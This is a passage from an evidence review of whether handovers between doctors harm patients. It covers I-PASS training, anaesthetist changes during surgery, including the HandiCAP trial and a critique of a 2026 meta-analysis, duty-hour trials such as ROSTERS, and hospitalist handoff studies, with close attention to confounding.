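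There is good evidence that training improves handovers, but much weaker evidence that better handovers reduce harm. For planning, the 30% reduction is the optimistic end of a range that includes no effect. These studies compare handover methods, while research on operations and on doctors' working hours examines whether a change of doctor harms patients in the first place.

### Whether use fades

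Posters and workshops often work best when new. Data collection in the 2014 study ended six months after the hospitals had finished introducing I-PASS, and the 32-hospital study followed its teams for a year after they started. Harvard Medical School reports that the 32 hospitals were still using I-PASS a year after that study ended, but gives no figures for how many of their handovers followed it.

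The longest measured follow-up comes from orthopaedic surgery. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers from before the programme and from one, six, nine and 18 months after it. Eight of the nine items they looked for were more common at 18 months than before the programme, and use of the format stayed well above its original level throughout. They found no significant change in readmissions or in complications such as urinary infections.

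Recent evaluations also measure the quality of handovers rather than harm to patients. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* reports three rounds of audits at Dongola Specialized Hospital in Sudan between November 2023 and September 2025. Doctors stated the severity of the illness in 22% of handovers in the first round and in more than two-thirds in the second, after workshops and role-play. *Impact of I-PASS handover training on compliance and communication quality* (2026) reports that handovers from an emergency department to medical wards became clearer and more complete after training. According to its conclusion, this should not be treated as proof that patients were safer.

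Regular reminders may help to prevent a decline. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (2026), a study of another Sudanese hospital, credits short daily reminders at morning meetings and visible support from senior doctors. The study had no comparison unit without the reminders, so this is the researchers' impression rather than a finding. Most of the evidence comes from trainees, whose seniors can require them to use the method. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (2025) leaves open whether more experienced doctors will keep using it.

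Electronic records make it easier to notice if use declines. *From Emails to EMR* (2025) describes how a palliative care team at a cancer centre replaced its handover emails with an I-PASS form in the patient's record. The team then ran monthly and random checks on how often clinicians used the form, aiming for 90% within six months. Such checks can show whether someone filled in the form, but not whether the incoming doctor repeated the plan aloud. This read-back was rare among the emergency doctors whom Maughan and colleagues watched.

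## Replacing the anaesthetist during an operation

An anaesthetist sometimes goes off duty during an operation, and a colleague takes over. This handover is easier to study than one on a ward because one clinician is in charge of one patient's anaesthetic, the change happens partway through, and hospital records later show whether the patient died or had a serious complication. Researchers can also compare these operations with the many that have no handover. They can't make that comparison on wards, where staff change every day.

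A poor handover during an operation could do a lot of harm, because the anaesthetist keeps the patient unconscious and controls breathing and blood pressure. Saager, Hesler and colleagues (2014), in *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care*, observe that anaesthetists must often decide quickly, from what they already know, without consulting the records. But the incoming anaesthetist may also notice something the first one missed. Sun, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, cite evidence for both effects. In a survey of 216 American anaesthetists, 93% knew of complications or mismanagement after poor handovers. In interviews published in 1982, anaesthetists described cases in which the person taking over discovered an error or its cause.

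Reported handover rates range from 2% to 40% of operations, according to *Enhancing Physician Satisfaction and Patient Safety Through an Artificial Intelligence–Driven Scheduling System* (2025). The rates vary partly because researchers define handovers differently. The strictest studies count only complete handovers between senior doctors, in which the outgoing anaesthetist does not come back. Others also count changes of trainee or nurse under a supervisor who stays.

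### What hospital records show

The largest study, by Jones and colleagues (2018), covers 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario, Canada, between 2009 and 2015. In Ontario one anaesthetist usually looks after one patient, and a replacement who stays until the end of the operation uses a special billing code. The researchers used that code to identify 5,941 complete handovers, or 1.9% of operations. Within 30 days, 44% of the patients whose anaesthetist was replaced had died, returned to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the others.

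However, operations with a handover were longer, averaging 321 minutes compared with 199 for the others, and more of them were urgent or emergency cases (42% compared with 28%). The researchers estimated how likely each patient was to have a handover, given the patient's age and illnesses, the hospital, and the type, length and urgency of the operation. They then gave extra weight to unexpected cases, such as a handover during a short planned operation, which made the groups similar on everything they had measured. This reduced the difference from 14.1 percentage points to 6.8, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 4.5 to 9.1. If handovers caused all of the remaining difference, they harmed one extra patient in every 15.

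Sun and colleagues studied 102,156 heart operations at all 11 of Ontario's cardiac surgery centres between 2008 and 2019, during which complete handovers rose from 0.7% of operations to 2.9%. Of the 1,926 patients who had a complete handover, 6.9% died within 30 days, compared with 2.2% of the rest. After similar weighting, the hazard ratio was 1.89 (1.41 to 2.54). A hazard ratio compares death rates over time and can be read much like a relative risk. When the researchers adjusted by regression instead, the hazard ratio was 1.50, so the estimated effect depends a good deal on the method.

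The researchers found no clear increase in a list of other serious outcomes, including severe stroke, new heart failure and dialysis (hazard ratio 1.09, 0.79 to 1.49). That is a little surprising if handovers cause many more deaths, since the same mistakes would probably also leave more survivors badly harmed. However, the interval is wide enough to include a moderate increase.

Saager and colleagues found a much smaller effect at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio, where 39% of 135,810 patients had at least one handover during non-cardiac surgery. The proportion who died in hospital or had a serious complication rose from 8.8% with no handover to 21.2% with four or more. After the researchers adjusted for the length and start time of the operation, the diagnosis, the procedure and other factors, each additional handover was associated with 8% higher odds of harm (5% to 10%). They estimated that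 this meant four to eight more patients harmed per 1,000 handovers, which is roughly a tenth of the Ontario figure.

Other studies have found no association between handovers and adverse outcomes. Terekhov, Ehrenfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Intraoperative Care Transitions Are Not Associated with Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, analysed 140,754 anaesthetics at another American university hospital and counted the same kinds of complication as the Cleveland team. Their odds ratio for each additional handover was 0.957 (0.895 to 1.022). This interval does not overlap with Cleveland's, so the disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance. Either handovers were more dangerous in Cleveland, or one of the teams failed to adjust for something important. Kannampallil, Lew and Pfeifer (2021), in *Association between paediatric intraoperative anaesthesia handover and adverse postoperative outcomes*,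 found no association among children either.

### How confounding can imitate harm

A handover can look dangerous even when it does no harm. Suppose a hospital carries out 1,000 short operations and 1,000 long ones. Patients come to harm after 10% of the short operations and 30% of the long ones, whether or not the anaesthetist changes. Handovers are rare in short operations and common in long ones, so the overall rate of harm is higher in operations with a handover.

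| Operations | Harmed, with a handover | Harmed, without a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Long | 180 of 600 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| All | 190 of 700 (27%) | 210 of 1,300 (16%) |

Comparing short operations with short ones and long ones with long ones gives the correct relative risk of 1. Calculating it from the bottom row alone gives 1.7.

In *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019) analysed 12,111 operations at two hospitals in Atlanta. In each operation, a senior anaesthetist supervised a trainee or nurse who stayed in the room. Operations in which the supervisor changed lasted 246 minutes on average, compared with 131 minutes for the others. The researchers calculated the odds ratio for harm three times, adjusting for more factors each time.

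| Factors adjusted for | Odds ratio, supervisor changed | Odds ratio, supervisor and in-room anaesthetist both changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 | 1.89 |
| Age, sex and severity of illness | 1.51 | 1.76 |
| The same, plus length and complexity of the operation and whether it began in the evening or at a weekend | 1.05 | 1.12 |

The length, complexity and timing of the operation accounted for nearly all of the apparent harm, and age, sex and illness for little of it. However, the last odds ratio has an interval of 0.96 to 1.31, so these data are compatible with no effect and with an effect larger than Cleveland's.

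Adjusting for the length of the operation can also understate the harm from handovers. If a muddled handover slows the operation down, the adjusted estimate will leave out any harm caused by the delay.

Jones and colleagues adjusted for the length of the operation, and their result barely changed when they modelled length differently, so length alone probably does not explain the Ontario result. But their billing records did not give the time of the handover or the reason for it, and they did not adjust for anything that had gone wrong in the operating theatre beforehand. Suppose a patient bleeds heavily at two in the afternoon and the surgeons take three hours to control the bleeding. The anaesthetist's shift ends, and a colleague takes over at five. If the patient later has kidney failure because of the bleeding, the analysis would associate it with the handover, even though the damage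 came first.

### The HandiCAP trial

Random assignment deals with this problem because it makes handovers equally likely in easy and difficult operations. In *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022), Meersch, Weiss and colleagues report HandiCAP, a randomised trial at 12 German centres between June 2019 and June 2021. They enrolled 1,817 adults with severe illnesses having major surgery expected to last at least two hours. They assigned 908 to a complete handover and 909 to none, and analysed 1,772 patients.

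In the handover group, a new anaesthetist took over a median of 144 minutes after the anaesthetic began. The main outcome was death, readmission or a serious complication within 30 days.

| Outcome within 30 days | Handover | No handover | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 268 of 891 | 284 of 881 | 0.89 (0.72 to 1.10) |
| Death | 19 of 889 | 30 of 873 | 0.61 (0.34 to 1.10) |
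| Readmission | 115 of 888 | 136 of 872 | 0.80 (0.61 to 1.05) |
| Serious complication | 195 of 890 | 189 of 874 | 1.02 (0.81 to 1.28) |

Meersch and colleagues found that 2.5 percentage points fewer patients were harmed when there was a handover, but chance could easily explain the difference. The confidence interval ran from 6.8 points fewer to 1.9 points more. For patients and handovers like these, the trial therefore rules out an increase close to the 6.8 points found in Ontario. It also makes an increase in deaths as large as Ontario's unlikely, although only 49 patients died in total.

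The trial does not show that handovers are harmless, because its interval includes an increase of 1.9 points in the share of patients harmed. That would mean one more patient harmed in about every 53 handovers, which would matter a great deal in a hospital with thousands of them. The interval also includes Cleveland's odds ratio of 1.08. Among patients as ill as these, about a third of whom came to harm anyway, that ratio would mean 1.7 more patients harmed per 100. A trial would need many more than 1,800 patients to detect a difference that small.

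None of the centres had a standard handover protocol, so the result does not depend on a good checklist. However, according to the Rethinking Clinical Trials website's summary of a talk by Melanie Meersch-Dini, the trial's lead researcher, her team told the anaesthetists what information to pass on, but not how. Their handovers may have been better than usual, because staff who have just received a list of topics probably leave out less.

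Blinding was also incomplete. According to ESAIC, a European society of anaesthetists and intensive care doctors, the anaesthetist in the room did not know that the patient was in the trial, but the supervising anaesthetist did. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, rated the trial at high risk of bias for this reason. A supervisor who knew about the handover could have watched that patient more closely. This might have hidden a small harm, but probably not one as large as the one reported in Ontario.

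### Why the trial and the records disagree

Unmeasured confounding is the most likely reason for at least part of the gap. Sun and colleagues found that handovers were associated with more deaths only when the operation had begun in regular working hours (hazard ratio 2.14), which fits this explanation. A heart operation that starts in the morning and is still under way when the anaesthetist leaves has often taken longer than planned, perhaps because something went wrong. An operation that starts at night may have a handover simply because the morning shift has arrived. But Saager and colleagues found an association in operations that began outside regular hours, so the pattern may be specific to Ontario's heart patients or due to chance.

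The handovers also differed. In Ontario, the only anaesthetist on the case left. In Germany, a supervisor covering three or four operating theatres remained responsible and could fill in a missing detail. HandiCAP also excluded night and weekend surgery, when fewer colleagues are around to help. Handovers could therefore be nearly harmless under the trial's conditions but still dangerous in an emergency at night.

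The benefit of a rested replacement probably varies as well. The anaesthetics in HandiCAP lasted a median of about four and a half hours and took place during the day, so most of the anaesthetists who stayed to the end were probably not exhausted. The trial therefore mainly measures the harm from lost continuity, with little harm from fatigue to weigh against it. Trials of doctors' working hours compare the two harms over much longer periods of duty. In Ontario, the incoming anaesthetist may not have been rested. Sun and colleagues mention that hospitals assign on-call staff to take over long cases, and an on-call doctor may already have worked all day.

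Terekhov and colleagues found signs that rest helps. According to Zou and colleagues' summary of that study, patients whose anaesthetist took a break had 7% lower odds of harm. Confounding may make breaks look safer than they are, because anaesthetists are more willing to leave when the operation is going well.

The trial is the better guide for a planned daytime handover with a supervisor nearby, where the harm from changing anaesthetists is probably small. For nights and emergencies we have only records, and we can't use them to separate the effect of the handover from the effect of the circumstances that led to it.

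### Pooling fourteen studies

In June 2026, Zou and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. It covers 14 studies and more than a million patients, but only one study, HandiCAP, was randomised. They pooled eight studies and calculated a relative risk of 1.44 (1.23 to 1.69) for death and serious complications together. If handovers caused this whole difference, they would raise the risk by almost half.

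The eight studies also include Hyder and colleagues' study of 927 patients who had bowel surgery at an American hospital, and Saha and Segal's study of 121,077 operations at a medical centre in North Carolina.

| Study | Patients or operations | Adjusted ratio for harm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyder and colleagues | 927 | 1.44 (1.09 to 1.91) |
| Jones and colleagues | 313,066 | 1.23 (1.16 to 1.32) |
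| Saha and Segal | 121,077 | 1.09 (1.05 to 1.12) |
| Saager and colleagues, per handover | 135,810 | 1.08 (1.05 to 1.10) |
| O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues, supervisor changed | 12,111 | 1.05 (0.92 to 1.19) |
| Terekhov and colleagues, per handover | 140,754 | 0.96 (0.90 to 1.02) |
| Kannampallil and colleagues | 78,321 | 0.92 (0.75 to 1.13) |
| Meersch and colleagues | 1,772 | 0.89 (0.72 to 1.10) |

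The pooled figure of 1.44 looks wrong. Seven of the eight adjusted ratios are below 1.44 and the eighth equals it, so no average of them could be that high. Their simple average is about 1.08. Before adjustment, however, the ratios in Ontario, Cleveland and Atlanta were all about 1.5. Zou and colleagues describe their pooled figure as adjusted, but it seems likely that they used raw numbers of patients for at least some of the studies. If so, much of the increase it shows comes from confounding that the original researchers had adjusted for.

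Better arithmetic would still not settle the dispute. I², which estimates the share of variation between studies that is not due to chance, was 97.6% here. Some studies count the replacement of the only anaesthetist and others a change of nurse under the same supervisor. An average of such different events may not describe what happens at any real hospital. Pooling also cannot remove a bias that most of the studies share. If sicker patients with longer operations have more handovers everywhere, adding records makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate. Zou and colleagues left out each study in turn to check that no single one was responsible for their result, but this would not reveal an error common to 13 of them. An earlier meta-analysis, from 2020, had the same difficulty. According to Sun and colleagues, it gave a relative risk of 1.40 for death, with an I² of 98%.

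The 2026 paper also misdescribes some of the studies it includes. It labels both Ontario studies as single-centre, although one covers major surgery across the province and the other covers all 11 of its cardiac centres. It then lists single-centre design among the weaknesses of the evidence. It marks the factors that Sun and colleagues adjusted for as "not mentioned", although they published a long list, and it prints Terekhov's 0.957 as 0.975. All 13 non-randomised studies received the same quality score, 8 out of 9, so the score cannot help a reader decide which to trust.

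The pooled figure for deaths must also count many patients twice. Jones and colleagues included more than 50,000 heart operations in Ontario between 2009 and 2015, and Sun and colleagues covered Ontario's heart operations from 2008 to 2019.

### A structured handover for anaesthetists

If handovers do cause some harm, a better method might reduce it. In 2019 the hospital where Saha and Segal worked began promoting a structured handover tool built into the electronic record. The tool displays the drugs given, fluids, blood loss and notes from before the operation. Yaster, Schwartz and Heitmiller add in *Checklist for intraoperative handoffs* that the tool prompts the two anaesthetists to discuss expected changes, concerns and the plan for after surgery.

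Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist's *Quality Improvement Initiative Increased Patient Safety and Reduced Adverse Effects During Handovers* (2023) reports that use of the tool rose from about 30% of handovers to 90%, while the extra risk associated with a handover fell. Segal called these the first data showing that structured handovers improve patients' outcomes. That can be true only of anaesthesia, because in 2014 Starmer and colleagues had reported fewer errors on children's wards after I-PASS was introduced.

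The evidence has the same weakness as the I-PASS study, because Saha and Segal compared one hospital with itself from 2016 to 2021. They counted a handover as structured if someone had opened the tool, and did not check what the two anaesthetists said to each other. Yaster and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about checklists, quote Saha and Segal's view that only a randomised trial, probably one that assigns whole hospitals, could show that the tool caused the improvement.

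## Shorter shifts and more handovers among hospital doctors

A trainee doctor who goes home after 16 hours instead of 28 is less tired, but a colleague has to look after her patients for the other 12 hours, which adds at least one handover. A rule that shortens shifts therefore makes patients less safe if the added handovers do more harm than the tiredness would have done.

Many countries have limited trainees' hours. Shea, Silber and colleagues (2018) report in *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety* that New Zealand has capped the working week at 72 hours since 1985, and that the European limit of 48 hours has covered doctors in training since 2000. In the United States, New York State acted first, after the case of Libby Zion, a patient who died in 1984, made trainees' long hours a public concern. In 2003 the Accreditation Council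 for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which oversees American doctors' training, limited trainees to 80 hours a week and 24 hours a shift, plus four hours for handing over. In 2011 it cut interns' shifts to 16 hours. Critics objected that more handovers would put patients at risk, and in 2017 ACGME allowed interns to work 24 to 28 hours again.

Laboratory studies leave little doubt that tired doctors perform worse. Osborne and Parshuram (2014), in *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety*, cite an analysis of 60 studies, in which trainee doctors' test performance fell by 1.5 standard deviations after less than 30 hours awake. That would move an average performer into the bottom tenth. It is harder to establish how much this affects patients, and whether the extra handovers from shorter shifts cancel the benefit of rest.

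### A covering doctor from another team

Much of the concern about handovers goes back to one study of a city teaching hospital. Petersen, Brennan and colleagues (1994), in *Does housestaff discontinuity of care increase the risk for preventable adverse events?*, examined all 3,146 patients admitted to its medical service over four months. Trainee doctors confidentially reported unexpected complications of treatment that lengthened a patient's stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. Three senior doctors confirmed 124 of these events and judged 54 potentially preventable.

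Of the patients with a potentially preventable event, 26% were under a covering doctor (a trainee from outside their usual team) when it began, compared with 12% of similar patients chosen for comparison. The odds ratio was 3.5, and it rose to 6.1 after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how ill the patients were.

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 6.1 is wide, from 1.4 to 26.7, because 26% of 54 is only 14 patients. If that ratio is right and covering doctors caused the whole difference, they caused about 12 of those 14 events. At the lower end of the interval, they caused about four. The way the researchers collected reports could also have inflated the ratio, since a doctor may find it easier to report something that went wrong under a colleague.

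Others had raised the problem before Petersen and colleagues. AHRQ's *Problems in Care Continuity* lists a 1990 study in which patients admitted by night doctors stayed longer and had more tests, and a 1993 study in which limits on working hours were associated with more complications. But Petersen and colleagues' 1994 study concerned preventable harm, and they warned that hospitals should watch the results of shorter hours carefully.

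Later studies have mostly not found the same danger. AHRQ PSNet's *Inpatient housestaff discontinuity of care and patient adverse events* (2016) summarises a study at three hospitals that found no relationship between changes of trainee and adverse events. AHRQ PSNet's *The effect of hospitalist discontinuity on adverse events* (2015) reports the same for changes between hospitalists, fully trained doctors who specialise in the care of hospital patients. *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors* cites a study of intensive care in which each day with a covering doctor at night was associated with 23% lower odds of death. Earlier work by the *Cross-checking* team also found that emergency patients came to less harm when more than one doctor was involved, including through a handover.

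The hospital in the 1994 study may have been worse at handovers than those in the later studies, or the second doctor's fresh view of a case may sometimes outweigh the lack of familiarity with it. The 1994 odds ratio is best read as evidence that an unfamiliar doctor can be dangerous, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous one usually is.

### Surgery and internal medicine

In two large trials, researchers tested the American limits by exempting some hospitals from them. They randomly assigned whole training programmes either to the existing rules or to more flexible ones that allowed longer shifts. Both trials tested for non-inferiority, meaning whether the new arrangement, here the longer shifts, was worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen beforehand.

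Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues ran the first of these trials, called FIRST, and reported it in *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (2016). They randomised 117 general surgery programmes for the academic year 2014–15. These programmes covered 151 hospitals, according to Henry's *Findings on flexible duty hours for medical residents*. Limiting shifts made no difference to the rate of death or serious surgical complications.

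Northwestern University (2016), where Bilimoria worked, reported that trainees on flexible hours said patient safety and the quality of their training had improved. Henry reports that flexible hours also improved continuity of care but somewhat harmed trainees' personal lives. These opinions are useful evidence about continuity but weak evidence about safety, because a surgeon who stays to finish an operation is likely to feel that the patient is better off.

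FIRST influenced ACGME's decision to restore long shifts for interns. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, doubt that FIRST could support such a general conclusion. They point out that most first-year surgical trainees spend less than half their time in the operating theatre. The FIRST researchers also let each hospital decide how to change its schedules, and did not record how many patients each trainee looked after.

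The second trial, iCOMPARE, covered 63 internal medicine programmes in 2015–16. Its flexible rules kept the 80-hour week but raised the limit on interns' shifts from 16 hours to 24, plus four for handing over. Shea and colleagues planned to compare each programme's death rate with its own rate the year before, then compare the changes in the two groups. This corrects for programmes that treat sicker patients and for improvements that happen everywhere. They counted deaths within 30 days among patients who had one of a list of common and dangerous conditions and were insured by Medicare, the American government scheme mainly for people over 65.

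iCOMPARE found no change in mortality either, as Landrigan and colleagues report. The margin was one percentage point, against an expected death rate of 11%. The trial could therefore give reasonable assurance that longer shifts did not cost as much as one extra life per 100 patients, but it could easily miss a smaller difference. Landrigan and colleagues consider its statistical power inadequate. They have argued for shorter shifts for years, but on this point the trial's own protocol bears them out.

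Both trials also tested permission to work long shifts rather than the shifts themselves. Shea and colleagues compare this to a drug trial that counts everyone who receives a prescription, whether or not they take the pills. Any programme that had flexible rules but kept its interns on short shifts would have diluted any difference between the groups. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens when a regulator relaxes a limit than of what happens to a patient whose doctor has been awake all night.

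### Intensive care

Two smaller trials, both led by Landrigan, changed doctors' schedules and counted errors as well as deaths. In the first, published in 2004, 20 interns in one adult intensive care unit worked both a schedule with 30-hour shifts and one with 16-hour shifts. Osborne and Parshuram report 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the long shifts and 100.1 on the short ones. A serious error is one that harms a patient or could easily have done so. Errors that caused harm were about equally common, at 38.6 and 38.5. The short shifts therefore reduced only near misses, although a trial in a single unit could have missed a modest reduction in harm.

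The second trial, ROSTERS, ran in six American children's intensive care units between July 2013 and March 2017 and covered 7,099 admissions. Three units began with their usual schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, and three with day and night shifts of 16 hours or less. After four months to adjust and eight months of data collection, each unit switched to the other schedule. The researchers counted errors much as in the 2014 I-PASS study, but doctors also observed the trainees around the clock, for a total of 72,102 hours.

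| Average for the six units | Shifts of 24 hours or more | Shifts of 16 hours or less |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee's working hours per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Trainee's hours of sleep per week | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| 24-hour periods with under four hours' sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per trainee on duty | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Serious errors by trainees, per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| Serious errors by all staff, per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |

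Landrigan and colleagues found that trainees made more serious errors on short shifts, with a relative risk of 1.53 (1.37 to 1.72) after adjusting for differences between units and periods. They had expected short shifts to reduce errors. Tiredness cannot explain the increase, because trainees on short shifts slept more and did better on alertness tests.

The most obvious explanation is workload. In ROSTERS, each trainee had about 31% more patients on the short-shift schedule, based on the average numbers of patients and trainees on duty in each unit. In the 2004 trial, the hospital kept the workload constant by adding a fourth doctor to the usual three during the months with short shifts. In ROSTERS each unit arranged its own staffing, and overall there were fewer trainees on duty for the same number of patients. Landrigan and colleagues cite evidence that safety in intensive care may deteriorate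 once a doctor has more than seven patients a day. Trainees averaged just under seven patients on the long-shift schedule and well over seven on the short-shift schedule.

When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per trainee, the result depended on how they modelled workload. Treating it as a continuous quantity gave a relative risk of 0.54 (0.35 to 0.85), which would mean that short shifts almost halved serious errors. Dividing it into four bands gave 0.74, and dividing it into three gave 1.32. One reason is that they had only one workload figure for each unit on each schedule, twelve in total, from which to separate the effect of workload from the effects of the schedule and the unit. With so few figures, the choice of bands could easily change the result.

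Workload rose because the schedule changed. Even if the figure adjusted for workload were stable, it would estimate the effect of short shifts in a hospital that hired enough doctors to cover them. The trial's own figure of 1.53 measures the effect in hospitals that did not.

The differences between units fit the workload explanation. Trainees made more errors on the short shifts at the three units that started with the most patients per trainee, with relative risks of 1.51, 2.38 and 5.90. Errors fell by about three-quarters at the unit that started with the fewest, and did not clearly change at the other two. But Landrigan and colleagues looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and six units are too few to confirm it.

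Handovers are the other possible cause, since more patients changed hands each evening at all six units on the short-shift schedule. Landrigan and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result because errors rose at only three. They also found no obvious connection between these results and how each unit ran its handovers. Extra handovers therefore do not always raise the error rate, but they may still have done harm. A trainee with 8.8 patients also has more to pass on in the evening than one with 6.7, so a heavier workload could make each handover worse.

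Errors by staff whose schedules the trial did not change rose more than the trainees' own. Subtracting the trainees' errors from the total leaves 52.5 per 1,000 patient-days on the long-shift schedule and 84.2 on the short-shift one, an increase of about 60%. The trainees' own errors rose by 23% before adjustment. Overstretched trainees may have left more work to nurses and senior doctors, or caught fewer of their mistakes. The observers also knew which schedule was running and may have recorded more incidents on one than on the other.

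### The net effect of shorter shifts

In surgery and internal medicine, the trials found no measurable net effect of shift limits on deaths. In intensive care, short shifts reduced serious errors when the hospital added a doctor and increased them when workload rose. Shortening shifts without adding staff is unlikely to make patients safer and may make them less safe.

None of these results shows how much harm the loss of continuity causes by itself. Suppose tiredness on long shifts and the extra handovers on short shifts each cause ten extra errors per 1,000 patient-days. A trial comparing the two schedules would find no difference, just as it would if tiredness and handovers were both harmless. In the first case, a hospital could gain a great deal by combining short shifts with better handovers, but in the second it would gain nothing.

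Osborne and Parshuram acknowledge that errors caused by fatigue are hard to separate from errors caused by lost continuity of care, partly because several people care for each patient. They offer four explanations for the lack of benefit from shorter hours. First, tiredness may cause few harmful errors. Second, hours on duty may contribute little to tiredness. In the 2004 trial, interns slept only 20 minutes more for each hour less at work. Third, handovers and other side effects may cancel the gain. Fourth, supervisors may catch trainees' mistakes in any case. They regard the lack of improvement as the best evidence for the third explanation, but any of the other three would produce the same result.

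To separate the effects of fatigue and handovers, researchers would have to change one while holding the other steady. HandiCAP came close, because fatigue probably played little part in it. The duty-hour trials could not do this, because shorter shifts require more handovers.

### Changes of doctor in ordinary practice

Studies of routine records can compare patients who had a change of doctor with patients who did not, without needing a change in working hours. They face the same kind of confounding as the studies of anaesthetists, but from long hospital stays rather than long operations. I.M. Matters' *End-of-rotation handoffs associated with in-hospital mortality, study finds* (2016) describes a study of 230,701 patients in ten American veterans' hospitals. Patients who were in hospital when trainees moved to their next posting were more likely to die there, and the association was stronger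 after the limits on hours came in. That could mean that the limits made handovers more dangerous, but long-stay patients are more likely to be present at a changeover and would be at higher risk whoever looked after them.

Farid, Tsugawa and Jena (2021), in *Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality*, avoided much of this problem. Hospitalists usually work several days in a row and then hand over all their patients. Someone admitted a day or two before the end of such a block is more likely to change doctors than someone admitted under the same doctor five days earlier, and when each patient arrives is largely a matter of luck. The researchers compared deaths within 30 days of discharge between these two groups, using 597,288 admissions of Medicare patients between 2011 and 2016.

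| Patients | Admitted one or two days before the doctor's last day | Admitted six or seven days before | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6% | 10.6% | −0.03 (−0.18 to 0.12) |
| Sickest quarter | 27.8% | 26.8% | 0.95 (0.51 to 1.40) |
| Least ill quarter | 1.4% | 1.5% | −0.15 (−0.28 to −0.02) |

Overall, the timing made no difference. Among the sickest quarter of patients, about one more in 100 died when a change of doctor was likely. Farid and colleagues had planned to look at this group, but they treat the finding as exploratory and call for others to check it. The result was similar in hospitals with and without trainees. It also held after they allowed for how many days the doctor had worked, so accumulated tiredness probably does not explain it.

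The comparison understates the effect of a handover, because the researchers could not see handovers in the insurance records. They checked instead whether two hospitalists had billed for the same stay, which was 64% more likely in the group admitted late in the block. If this happened in 30% of the earlier group and 49% of the later one, a mortality difference of 0.12 percentage points, the upper end of the interval for all patients, would mean about 0.6 extra deaths per 100 actual changes of doctor. The same arithmetic gives about five extra deaths per 100 among the sickest patients. That seems too many for a handover alone, so chance or some remaining difference between the groups may account for part of it.

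Emergency departments are a harder test because patients arrive without a diagnosis and the doctors change several times a day. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* (Adadja, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2026) covers 21,136 visits by 17,148 patients at five hospitals in Québec City between April 2016 and March 2017, all of which ended in admission to hospital. The records did not mention handovers, so the researchers inferred one whenever a patient's time with the emergency doctors ran into another shift, unless a specialist saw the patient within the first hour of the new shift. By this definition, half of the visits involved at least one handover.

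Before adjustment, 7.8% of visits with a handover were followed by an in-hospital death, compared with 9.4% of visits without one. Specialists see the most critically ill patients quickly, before the shift changes, so confounding made handovers look safer than they are. After the researchers gave more weight to patients who might as easily have had a handover as not, the relative risk of death with a handover was 1.11 (0.94 to 1.30). It was 1.05 (0.92 to 1.20) when they counted every visit that crossed an official shift time (8 a.m., 4 p.m. or midnight) as a handover. They found no clear difference in intensive care admissions or length of stay either.

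Adadja and colleagues conclude that handovers were not associated with harm, but add that an 11% increase would matter clinically if real. At this death rate, it would mean nearly one more death per 100 visits. Their data also cover only admitted patients, so they would exclude a patient whom the incoming doctor wrongly sent home because the outgoing doctor had not mentioned a worrying symptom.

### Keeping one person who knows the patient

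Petersen and colleagues associated harm with care by doctors from another team, which suggests arranging shifts so that the incoming doctor already knows the patients. Arora, Reed and Fletcher (2014), in *Building continuity in handovers with shorter residency duty hours*, recommend that members of a team work successive shifts instead of all working the same hours and then handing over to an outsider. Teammates who both know a patient can also use the handover to question each other's assumptions and concentrate on new arrivals.

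They are especially concerned about the double handover, in which neither person has looked after the patient. Suppose two doctors in a team both work from seven in the morning until five. A covering doctor takes over until nine, and then briefs the night doctor on patients she knows only from being briefed herself. If instead one teammate works from seven until five and the other from eleven until nine, the second can brief the night doctor directly. The number of handovers is the same, but at each one the outgoing doctor has looked after the patients. The disadvantage is that the two doctors are on duty together for six hours instead of ten.

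Arora and colleagues admit that such schedules are difficult when a ward needs a large team or when the workload varies. They suggest that in those cases team members be present at least during the day, when most tests, procedures and decisions happen. Where double handovers remain, an up-to-date written summary matters more, because it comes from someone who knew the patient. They also want covering doctors to accept full responsibility. As an example, they give two replies to a specialist who telephones in the evening to ask whether a patient has had a blood test. One covering doctor says that it isn't her patient, and the other offers to find out.

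These proposals are reasonable, but Arora and colleagues give no evidence that patients do better under them. The 2004 trial offers some indirect support. Today's Hospitalist (2005) reports that the trial's designers avoided the usual night cover. Landrigan explained that it often replaces tired trainees with equally tired ones who don't know the patients. Serious errors fell, but the unit also had an extra doctor and shorter shifts, so the choice of night cover may have contributed little. HandiCAP found no harm from handovers when a supervisor stayed responsible throughout, but it had no comparison group without such a supervisor.

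Farid and colleagues suggest a cheaper measure: giving the sickest new patients to doctors who are starting a block, so that fewer of these patients change doctors early in their stay. This suggestion depends on their exploratory finding about the sickest patients, which they say other researchers should confirm first.

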